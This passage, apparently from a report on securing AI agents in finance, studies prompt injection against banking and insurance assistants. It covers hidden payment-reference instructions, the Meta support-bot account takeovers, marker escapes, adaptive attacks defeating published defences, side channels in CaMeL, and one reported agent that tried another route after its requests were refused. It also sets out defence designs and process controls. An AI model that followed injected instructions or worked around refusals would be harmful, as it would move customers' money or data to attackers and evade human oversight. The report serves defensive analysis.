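(user, target) ∉ *R*, but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

For example, an employee who isn't allowed to access the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent is allowed to access it and gives the employee the salaries.

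This definition fits direct injection better than the attack on bunq. The customer is allowed to see her own transactions, so (user, target) is in *R* and the request passes the test. The stranger who wrote the payment reference is the one without permission. A bank would have to apply the test to the author of each piece of text as well as to the logged-in user.

David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends a customer two cents can't order payments from the customer's account, so an assistant that has read the stranger's payment reference shouldn't be able to either. The rule is simple but restrictive in a banking app, because almost every transaction list contains text from strangers. An assistant that followed it strictly could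 read transactions or prepare payments, but not both in one conversation.

### What happened to Meta's support assistant

At the end of May 2026, hackers briefly took over the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which they explained how they asked Meta's AI support assistant to link the target's account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which let them reset the password. Meta confirmed that it had resolved the issue but didn't comment on the details in the video.

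The hackers also used a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home town. A network check for logins from unusual places would therefore have found little that looked suspicious. The attack reportedly failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, so a stronger identity check helped even though the assistant was just as easy to manipulate.

Willison (2026) thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, because the hackers had simply asked. In Willison's view, Meta's mistake was to connect a support bot to the whole account recovery process. A bank would make the same mistake if it let its assistant change the phone number that receives a customer's security codes.

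Six government cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies describe a confused deputy scenario and warn that an agent with too many privileges can make a single compromise much worse.

### Why the model can't be the boundary

Whether a request is harmful can depend on who sent it as well as on what it says. A request to link a new email address to an account is routine if the owner sent it, but theft if anyone else did. A model can interpret the request but cannot reliably verify who wrote it.

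Some attacks don't depend on meaning. The bank that Positive Security tested fixed its chatbot by displaying code as plain text, which requires no judgement about what the code is for. Some firewalls also search the text of web traffic for database commands and other known attacks, and a bank could add phrases typical of prompt injection to the search. But that would be a guardrail on the network, and an attacker could still reword the instruction to get past it.

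FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the financial industry, offers a better description of the boundary. Its *Information Leaked To Hosted Model* describes a "two-way trust boundary" between a financial firm and a model that another company runs. By default, the firm does not fully trust the model's inputs or its outputs. FINOS is mainly concerned with leaks of the data a firm sends or of data the model has memorised from somebody else. Business versions of hosted models usually don't train on customers' prompts, which reduces the risk from memorisation.

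The same principle works for prompt injection. The bank treats a payment reference as possibly hostile input and the model's answer as a proposal that other software has to check. This also makes sense when the bank runs the model on its own computers, because strangers can still write payment references even when there is no outside provider.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) places the model outside the application's trust boundary. The paper examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools a model can call, but by default none of them checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised. For instance, if a developer gives an agent a refund tool, the software will accept whatever amount and destination the model supplies.

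In one demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic simulated a manipulated model with a fixed output that requested changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's standard code made the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the identical request through a separate program that compared the account with a list of verified ones, and the program rejected it. A format check would have let the request through because it was correctly formatted. The list has to come from people or systems that the model can't influence, or an attacker could have the new account added first.

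The merchant system was simulated, and the audit covers only default settings. Banks can add their own checks, but Brauchler (2026), in *AI Security in Financial Services*, reports from security assessments at banks, insurers and asset managers that many organisations still lack independent enforcement, so their other systems may act on a manipulated model's decision as if it were valid. Brauchler works for NCC Group, which sells such assessments, and doesn't say how many firms had the problem.

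### One payment description and six checks

Suppose a bank's assistant can read transactions and pay bills. A stranger sends a customer €0.02 with a description that tells the assistant to pay €400 to the stranger's account. The next day, the customer asks the assistant to look through her transactions and pay her electricity bill.

| Layer | What reaches it | What it can decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
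| Firewall | A message from the payment network, and later a connection from the customer's phone | Whether to accept traffic from that source | Passes |
| Login | The customer's correct password and security code | Whether she is the customer | Passes |
| Application permissions | A request to read her transactions and use the payment tool | Whether her assistant may do these things | Passes |
| Guardrail | The text of the description | Whether it resembles an attack | Passes if the wording is careful, as at bunq |
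| Model | The description, her question and the bank's instructions, all in one text | What to answer and which tool to call | Follows the stranger's instruction in this example |
| Payment rule | An amount and an account number | Whether she has paid this account before | Stops the payment |

The payment rule uses less information than the guardrail or the model. It only compares an account number with a list and never receives the description, so clever wording can't affect it.

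The earlier layers are still useful. The application permissions limit the assistant to this customer's records, so the same injection can't fetch anyone else's. The firewall and the login stop attackers who try to reach the database directly.

But the payment rule would not have helped at bunq, because that attack ended with a false login request and never reached the payment system. If the customer had typed her password into an outside page, the bank would have seen a valid login. A bank therefore also needs rules about what its assistant may display. Blue41 advises against letting assistants freely generate links or ask for login details. A program can enforce a ban on outside links fairly easily, but it can't easily recognise a message that persuades the customer to phone a fraudster.

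### JPMorgan Chase's letter to its suppliers

Opet (2025), JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, argues in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* that segmentation also weakens when a bank connects outside software directly to its internal systems. Banks used to keep their public websites and APIs separate from their core systems. An outside request ended at the first layer, and another program controlled what was passed on.

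Many online services now connect directly to a firm's data with an access token. Opet's example is an AI service that organises calendars and has read-only access to the company's email. An intruder who takes over the service can read confidential messages without crossing any of the bank's internal barriers. In Opet's view, such connections merge two checks that banks used to make separately, who is connecting and what they are allowed to do, so the bank may hardly check the second once it has accepted the token.

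The letter is strong evidence that a large bank no longer considers segmentation sufficient, but weaker evidence for a boundary at the model, because it is about online software in general and mostly about compromised suppliers and stolen tokens. Opet writes that JPMorgan had to isolate certain suppliers after incidents over the previous three years, so being able to cut a connection still mattered. One of the solutions in the letter is for customers to host the software themselves, which brings it back inside the bank's own network.

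### The case for a wider boundary

Network controls can stop stolen data from leaving even after an attacker has fooled the model. The bank in Positive Security's test had no content security policy, a list the browser uses to limit which outside sites a page may load code from or send data to. A strict policy should have stopped the page from loading the testers' code or sending data to their server, whatever the chatbot wrote.

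Lists of approved outbound addresses have to be narrow. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison warns against approving every address under a cloud company's domain, because an attacker can set up a server there too. Outbound limits also don't stop a false payment, which leaves through the bank's own payment system, or a link that the customer opens on her phone.

Isolation is valuable for similar reasons, but banks often have less of it than they think. Brauchler regularly finds supposedly isolated AI systems that share infrastructure with other services and hold credentials for internal applications. These systems need proper isolation, which is largely a job for the people who run the network.

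Many breaches also have nothing to do with how a model interprets text. In *Who Secures the AI Around the AI?*, Agarwal (2026) predicts that the next major breach in finance is more likely to start with an insecure API, a compromised supplier or vulnerable software than with the model. Agarwal runs a company that sells app security and offers no data for this prediction, but known cases such as the supplier breaches at JPMorgan, Visa and Mastercard are consistent with it. By contrast, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes financial losses to two hidden-prompt campaigns that Zscaler found, but an AI system wrote the summary, which doesn't identify a bank or insurer among the victims.

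Even the new checks can run on the network. According to Mellafe Zuvic, the program that rejected the false payout account could run inside the application, beside it, or at a central gateway that every tool call passes through. At the gateway, it would be a network control that enforces a business rule.

### How much of the claim survives

The claim that the security boundary moves to the process largely holds for prompt injection. Network and login controls lack the information to recognise the attack, but a check on the proposed action can block that action without interpreting the text. The exception is harm done by words alone, such as false advice or a phishing message, which may never be checked against a business rule.

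The security boundary does not move to the model. Better training and guardrails help by making attacks less likely to succeed, but a bank still shouldn't let the model's answer authorise a payment.

For a bank's security as a whole, it is more accurate to say that the boundary widens than that it moves. A bank that neglected its firewalls and API keys to add AI checks would make older attacks easier, and criminals already know how to carry those out. Some measures help against both older and AI-specific attacks, such as giving each agent its own identity and narrow, short-lived permissions, as IT Finanzmagazin recommends.

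## How far can defences in and around the model be trusted?

Marked-up prompts, classifiers and better training make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but they don't rule it out. Designs that fix an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text can make some actions impossible, whatever that text contains, but they also stop the agent from doing much of its ordinary work.

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on the AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. The last column of the table shows a harder test from *AutoDojo* (2026), in which an attacking model rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The agent in that test was the smaller GPT-4o mini.

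| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.0% | 82.7% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% | 46.8% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 36.3% |
| Injection detector | Checks tool results with a classifier | 9.5% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
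| Progent | Restricts tool calls with rules that a model derives from the request | 11.5% | 78.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | Plans before reading untrusted text and tracks where values came from | 0.2% | 38.0% | Not tested |
| Kairos | Holds doubtful actions until a second model reviews them | 2.7% | 85.1% | 8.8% |

Kairos is the team's own system. They ran each set-up once, so the small gap between spotlighting and no defence means little. Both agent models are old, which makes the table more useful for comparing defences than for estimating a bank's risk today.

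### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence to add is to put markers around a payment reference and tell the model that everything between them is data. If the markers never change, an attacker who learns them can write the closing marker into the reference, so the text after it seems to come from the bank.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, pick a pair of markers at random for each request. With *n* possible pairs, an attacker who knows the whole list guesses the right one with probability 1/*n*. After a wrong guess, the injection still succeeds with some probability *p*, because the model may obey text even when the markers around it are intact. The overall chance of success is

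1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *p*.

With 100 pairs and *p* at 5%, this comes to 5.95%. With a million pairs, it would still be about 5%. Random markers therefore make it hard for an attacker to break out of the data field, as SQL injection does, but they don't stop the model from following an instruction inside it.

Wang and colleagues used 1,200 prepared attacks on an agent that summarised text, and report that between 1.8% and 8.2% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks could change in response to the defence.

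### Ten hostile payments in a million

An injection classifier is usually a small language model that developers have trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each new text, and the firm blocks any text that scores above a threshold it has chosen. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more messages from honest customers.

Suppose a bank checks 1,000,000 payment descriptions, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest descriptions. It raises about 10,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 is real. If an employee needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 333 hours.

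Measured error rates can be much worse. Yang and colleagues tested three general safety classifiers on their financial tasks. The table shows their results applied to the same million descriptions.

| Classifier | Attacks caught | Honest requests flagged | Hostile descriptions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 9 or 10 | 10,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% | 6 | 299,000 |
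| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% | 4 | 439,000 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% | 2 | 121,000 |

These classifiers would probably flag fewer real payment descriptions, since "rent October" sounds less suspicious than a request to approve a loan. The test also had only 107 honest requests. But the false-alarm rate would have to be tiny before staff could usefully review every alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the example classifier could flag only about one honest description in 105,000. To be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, the bank would have to run about 300,000 honest descriptions through it without a false alarm.

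The bank could instead have its software withhold flagged descriptions from the model, with no human review. The customer would still see them in her transaction list, but the assistant would be unable to explain 1% of her payments. An insurer has a harder choice, because withholding a medical report can delay a valid claim.

The 95% is also an average, so if all ten hostile descriptions use the same carefully chosen wording, they may all get through, as the one at bunq did.

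Checks on the output can be more reliable if ordinary code does them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking system that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Code that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check suits account numbers and passwords, which have a known form, but not false statements about what a policy covers.

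### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, followed by the application's developer, the user and finally the results of tools. As *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines this ranking, each source in turn narrows the set of possible answers, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave no acceptable answer.

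For example, if the bank's system prompt forbids revealing PINs, a payment reference can't override that rule. But the ranking only settles conflicts between instructions, so the definition, taken literally, would let a payment reference make the assistant praise a certain investment fund if nobody had thought to forbid it.

To teach GPT-5-Mini the ranking, Guo and colleagues gave it simple tasks in which a low-ranked message contradicted a high-ranked one. An attacking model wrote these messages during training and refined them against the latest version of GPT-5-Mini. A program graded the answers, for instance by searching for a forbidden word. Some tasks contained no conflict, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't score well by refusing everything.

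The trained model resisted 100% of attacks in one of OpenAI's fixed tests of prompt injection, up from 44% before training. Then 127 paid testers attacked it and revised their attempts. They succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original model. They made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, and only 0.4% of single attempts worked. When the same model screened the answers in a second check, they succeeded on 7.1% of tasks. The tasks were things like protecting a PIN, so these rates don't directly measure how often hidden text in an invoice would work.

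### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They broke all twelve in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

| Defence | Type | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
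|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | Prompt wording | Over 95% |
| RPO | Prompt wording, against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training, against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Every case tested |
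| MELON | Hidden test | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The hidden tests rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the retrieved text is probably causing them.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, so these percentages aren't forecasts for a bank. In the classifier tests, the attacking software also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger sending payment references normally sees neither the score nor the assistant's reply. With less feedback and a different agent, the attacks in *AutoDojo* succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard.

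Fixed tests had missed most of these weaknesses. Meta SecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks. That rate can also rise without an adaptive attacker. *AgentDyn* (2026) found a rate of 9.0% on a new set of more open-ended tasks.

Nasr and colleagues argued that training provides real protection only if the attacks improve along with the model. Guo and colleagues, including Nasr, later trained GPT-5-Mini this way. This was a clear improvement, but attacks still succeeded 11.7% of the time. When they trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate kept climbing.

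### Deciding before reading

A designer can also assume that the model will obey hostile text and build the system to limit the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What hidden text can still do |
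|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any results | Change the content of a planned step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
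| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives | Falsify values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Change the answer, if the retrieved text is hostile |

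An insurer could use map-reduce to find repair invoices among 200 uploaded files. A hostile file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it couldn't affect how the other 199 were classified. Context minimisation mainly guards against dishonest users. A customer's argument for a discount has less influence if it is removed from the model's context before the model writes the offer.

### How CaMeL tracks values

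*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which combines planning in code with two separate models and a record of where each value came from. Suppose a customer asks her bank's agent to pay her garage, a saved payee, the amount on its latest invoice.

1. A planning model reads only her request. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the garage's account and makes the payment.
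2. A reading model gets the amount from the invoice. It has no tools, so hidden text can make it return a wrong amount but can't make it start a payment.
3. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and with who may receive it. The account number comes from the saved payees, and the amount comes from the invoice.
4. Before the payment, a rule that the developers wrote checks the labels. It might accept an account number only if it comes from the saved payees.

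If the customer had asked only for a summary of her transactions, the program would contain no payment, and an instruction hidden in a transaction couldn't add one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that this restriction alone should defeat 97 of the 144 attack pairs in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The other 47 involve tools that the plan might use anyway, so stopping them depends on the label checks.

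Three teams have rerun CaMeL with its rules switched on. Hempel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.2% across the whole of AgentDojo, but CaMeL completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. On the banking tasks, Garby and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in the runs that finished. CaMeL completed 37.5% of those tasks, compared with about 67% to 71% with the rules off.

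All three teams were testing CaMeL against their own designs, but they agree closely on how secure it is and how much useful work it prevents. The tests may overstate the lost work for a bank, because nobody was there to approve blocked actions. In a banking app, the customer could check and confirm the payment. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, according to its developers.

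### What CaMeL leaves open

The largest gap arises when a task tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. If a customer asks the agent to pay a bill using the details on it, and the account number is false, the agent would send the money to the wrong account by doing what it was asked. This case is outside CaMeL's stated protection. Banning account numbers taken from documents would block the attack, but it would also block payment of every honest new bill.

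A plan can let a document determine which tools are used. Garby and colleagues turned off CaMeL's rules and asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any tool instruction in the file, and injections succeeded in two runs. The label checks therefore matter even though the planning model never reads the file.

CaMeL's tracking also has flaws. If a condition makes a program skip a line that would have changed a value, CaMeL doesn't mark the value as depending on that condition, although the unchanged value reveals whether the condition was true. CaMeL may also rerun a program after its rules block an attempt, and whether they blocked it can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. Fourteen such facts are enough to identify a balance below €10,000 to the nearest euro. To exploit these flaws, an attacker would need the planning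 model to write a suitable program, which is difficult for someone who controls only a payment reference.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it does little against a dishonest customer. It also probably wouldn't have prevented the false login message at bunq, because the customer there asked for a summary and the reading model would have written it from the hostile text.

### Later designs and a proof

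Newer designs try to recover the lost work or protect agents that remember earlier conversations. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and is asked by the user to pay it on Tuesday. SPA stores the account number with its "untrusted" label, so the number is still marked as untrusted on Tuesday. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%.

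Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that can mark a particular value as trusted in its plan. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both on the same task, paying a bill according to instructions in a file. Trusting values in this way made some legitimate tasks possible but also let those two attacks succeed.

Kairos puts the whole agent in a sealed environment and checks everything before it leaves. It can release an action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent keeps working with a temporary copy. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every doubtful action, the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks instead of 85.1%. Completing the rest depends on the judgement of a second model, which also reads untrusted text. Kairos can therefore guarantee that every irreversible action is checked, but not that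 the check is correct.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The extension protects the choice of actions but omits CaMeL's rules about values, so hostile text could still change what the agent types.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof-checking software to establish when such designs prevent leaks. The proofs compare an agent with an identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text. Injections cause no additional leaks if the agent's software permanently removes every tool an injection could use, no later than the first untrusted read. Removing the tools even one step later can allow additional leaks.

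Dongol also shows why the wording of an approval matters. If a customer approves "send a reply", a hidden instruction can use that approval to send her private data, but if she approves the exact reply, only that reply can be sent. The main proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker can't time the agent's steps. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out false payments by a bank's agent.

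### Lower odds or a closed route

| Defence | What it rules out | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Markers, classifiers, trained ranking | Nothing | |
| Output check in code | Releasing text that matches a known pattern | The secret appears in a form the code can recognise |
| Planning before reading | Tool calls that aren't in the plan | The plan doesn't tell the agent to obey a document |
| Planning plus labels on values | Also calls that use values from forbidden sources | The rules are complete and the tracking has no gaps |

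A bank's assistant that explains balances loses little usefulness under these designs, since summarising transactions never requires a payment. The insurer's claims agent is harder to protect because its job is to propose a payment based on an outsider's invoice. The insurer can require the account number to come from its own records, but the amount has to come from the invoice, and the insurer can't tell from a source label whether that amount is honest.

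## Which process controls limit the damage when the model is fooled?

A firm that lets an AI agent make payments has to plan for the agent obeying an attacker. Designs that separate planning from reading help less when the agent's job is to act on an outsider's invoice, and filters may also miss the attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's injection classifiers on 8,400 emails. The emails came in two versions that differed in one clause, in which the sender claimed authority for a request. Given one email of each kind, the newer classifier would rate the authority-claiming email as more suspicious about 59% of the time and the older one would do so 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

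Process controls restrict what the firm's other software will carry out, so they don't depend on recognising an attack. For example, the insurer's claims agent might be allowed to pay up to £500 without approval, only to the policyholder's verified account, and no more than £20,000 a day in total.

### Access to one claim at a time

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that its current task needs. When the claims agent opens a claim, the insurer's software could issue a token that covers only that claim, the policy and the repair-price guide, and expires when the agent finishes. An instruction hidden in the garage's invoice could then expose only one policyholder's file, whereas it could expose all 200,000 claims in a database if the agent had a permanent login.

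Permissions can also change while the agent works. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB's June 2026 draft favours granting and revoking an agent's access in real time, based on its behaviour and context. For example, an insurer might block access to the payment tool as soon as the agent opens a document with invisible text. Real-time control is a useful addition to fixed limits but a poor substitute for them, because it works only if the system detects the text.

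Each agent needs its own identity instead of a handler's login, for the same reasons that a customer's agent shouldn't use the customer's password. Separate identities also let the insurer enforce a dual-LLM design by giving payment access only to an agent that never reads outsiders' documents.

### Why a day's losses can't exceed £20,000

The payment software enforces the limits, and the model has no part in it. Before each automatic payment, the software checks three things:

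1. The amount is no more than £500.
2. The account number matches the policyholder's verified account in the policy system.
3. The day's automatic payments, including this one, come to no more than £20,000.

If any check fails, the software holds the payment for a claims handler. The software makes a payment only if it would keep the total paid at or below £20,000, so the total stays within that limit no matter how many attacks are made or how often they succeed. If 1,000 hidden instructions each make the agent request £500, the requests add up to £500,000, but the software pays only the first 40 and holds the other 960.

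This guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the limits, the running total or the verified account, and has no other way to send money, such as a separate refund tool. The software also has to reserve each amount against the limit before paying it. Otherwise, if the total stands at £19,800 and two £200 payments arrive at the same moment, both could pass the check and bring the total to £20,200. The total also needs to cover a rolling 24 hours. If it reset at midnight instead, an attacker could take £40,000 within a few minutes, half before midnight and half after.

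Paying claims only into the policyholder's verified account limits who can profit from an attack. A garage can still hide an instruction that makes the agent pay too much, but the money goes to the policyholder. To steal it, an attacker has to be a policyholder, work with one or get the verified account changed. The Instagram takeovers showed why the claims agent should not be able to change account details.

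Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, asks why anyone would give an AI agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). An agent may need tighter limits, because it could approve 40 false claims in a minute, which a dishonest claims handler couldn't do.

Limits also delay honest customers' claims. If a storm brings 100 honest claims of £300 each, the software will pay 66 and hold 34 for a handler. An attacker who only wants to cause trouble could use up the day's allowance so that honest claims have to wait.

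### What the cap leaves open

If the agent can email garages, a hidden instruction could make it attach the claimant's medical report. The payment limits wouldn't prevent this leak because no money moves. The insurer could restrict the agent to fixed message templates and to addresses that staff have checked.

**Wrongful refusals.** An attacker could make the agent refuse valid claims by planting an instruction in a document it consults for every claim, such as the repair-price guide. A manager who watched only the day's total payments would see an unusually low figure. The insurer can let the agent approve small claims by itself but have it send every refusal to a handler.

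The agent could enter false records, such as one that blames the wrong driver for a crash and might raise that driver's premium a year later. Insurers can limit the damage by keeping the original documents and letting the agent add entries but not overwrite old ones.

Slow theft can stay far below the daily cap. A group of policyholders who file ten false claims a week for £450 each would take £234,000 a year through about two payments per working day. If the insurer also limits automatic payments to £1,000 per policy per year, the group needs 260 policies, with two claims on each. If handlers also examine a random 5% of automatic payments afterwards, they have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of picking at least one of the group's 40 claims in four weeks, though they would still have to recognise it as false.

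A thief can also avoid the approval needed for a £3,000 repair payment by splitting it into six payments, each within the £500 limit. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from late 2026, asks whether firms control intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. Here, the software could compare the total of all payments on a claim with the £500 limit.

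### A second person, an outside record and time to cancel

Many firms already require dual authorisation for larger sums, meaning two people must approve the payment. The FSB's draft recommends this or a higher level of human approval when an agent's transaction exceeds a set value. The protection depends on the two people making different mistakes. If each independently misses half of all false claims, a quarter get past both. But if both rely on the same misleading AI summary without opening the file, the second approval adds almost no protection.

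Reconciliation compares the agent's work with a record that the agent didn't write. To check a repair cost, the insurer can ask the garage for the invoice total, using contact details it already has because a forged invoice may carry a forged phone number. Each morning, staff or software can compare the payments on the bank statement with the approved claims. This would reveal a payment that someone altered after approval, but not a false claim that the agent approved, because the payment would match the claim.

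Some actions are easier to undo than others. An instant bank transfer is hard to recover, but if an insurer releases automatic payments in a batch the next morning, staff have until then to cancel suspicious ones. They can restore a changed record if the system keeps the old version. Nobody can recall a medical report once a stranger has read it, so sending one needs a stricter check beforehand than paying £50.

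### Stopping the agent

A manager who suspects an attack has to be able to stop the agent at once. Cancelling its credentials in every system it can reach is the dependable way to do this, since a fooled model may ignore a message telling it to stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit set by those refusals.

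People may also react too slowly. An agent that makes one £500 payment a second would reach the £20,000 daily cap in 40 seconds. The insurer's software could suspend the agent after, say, ten payments in a minute. The daily cap would still limit the loss if this control failed.

Stopping the agent leaves half-finished work, and staff have to find out which payments and letters went out and which records changed. The Dubai Financial Services Authority distinguishes restoring a service from "trusted recovery", in which the firm also has good reason to rely on its data and transaction records. If an insurer restarts the agent without checking its memory, the attack could resume.

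All of this depends on the action log. Brauchler recommends recording the inputs, outputs, approvals and results of policy checks behind each decision. The agent must not be able to edit this log.

### Singapore's checkpoint before every action

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with a group of banks and technology companies. The proposed framework puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, and covers agents that make payments, place trades, approve credit or settle insurance claims.

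Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law firm's summary, describes how it works. The agent's proposal travels in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Four components then handle it:

1. **Agent identity** matches the proposal to a registered agent.
2. **The controls repository** supplies the rules that apply, which may come from regulation, the firm's policies, the product's terms or the customer's own instructions.
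3. **The disposition engine** compares the proposal with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
4. **The audit log** records the decision. Nobody can delete or change an entry without leaving a trace.

The table shows how an insurer might set up the four outcomes for its claims agent.

| Proposed payment | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| £320 to the verified account, first claim this year | Auto-execute | The software pays |
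| £320 to the verified account, third claim this year | Observe | The software pays and flags the claim for monitoring |
| £900 to the verified account | Escalate | A handler decides |
| £320 to an account number from the invoice | Deny | The software refuses |

According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can install SAFR in two ways. In the built-in version, the agent produces the record before each action. In the gateway version, separate software intercepts the agent's API calls. The gateway looks safer against prompt injection, because a manipulated agent in the built-in version might skip the record or misdescribe its action. In both versions, the reasons and evidence may come from an agent that has just read a hostile document. The rules should therefore rely on facts the engine can look up itself, such as the verified account number and the day's total.

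Mastercard, Visa, OCBC, the insurer Manulife and other companies contributed examples that suggest SAFR can fit into ordinary financial work, but routine use doesn't show how well it withstands an attacker. Firms are also free to ignore SAFR. It isn't regulatory guidance (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and MAS hasn't committed to making it mandatory (Fintech News Singapore).

SAFR's next phase extends the identity check to agents that customers bring themselves. On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a "know your agent" protocol (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). Through it, a bank will learn who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do, and where it comes from. The bank can then set terms for the agent and give it a separate secure channel. MAS also plans a trial in which agents move companies' money between accounts.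 Each company will set its agent's mandate, and the banks will decide on what terms to accept the agent's instructions.

### How well do people catch a bad action?

SAFR's "escalate" outcome is useful only if the person who receives the case notices what is wrong. Brauchler reports three problems from NCC Group's security tests. Attackers can hide instructions where reviewers won't see them. Some screens show the reviewer one action while the model performs another. Reviewers also trust the model's output too much, and are unlikely to spot subtle manipulation when they have many cases. Brauchler doesn't give figures for how often these problems occur. The best measurements come from programming, where agents often ask permission before they run a command.

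Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users make mistakes. According to Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Two reviewers who each independently caught 13.6% would together stop only about 25%.

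These figures probably make human review look worse than it would be in a claims department. A computer command is harder to read than a payment form, and trained handlers know what a suspicious invoice looks like. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with the classifier, which lets its agent work longer without interruption. The classifier's 89% may not hold against attackers who keep rewording a command, since such attackers have beaten many other classifiers. But the fall from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and a handler with a long queue could easily do the same.

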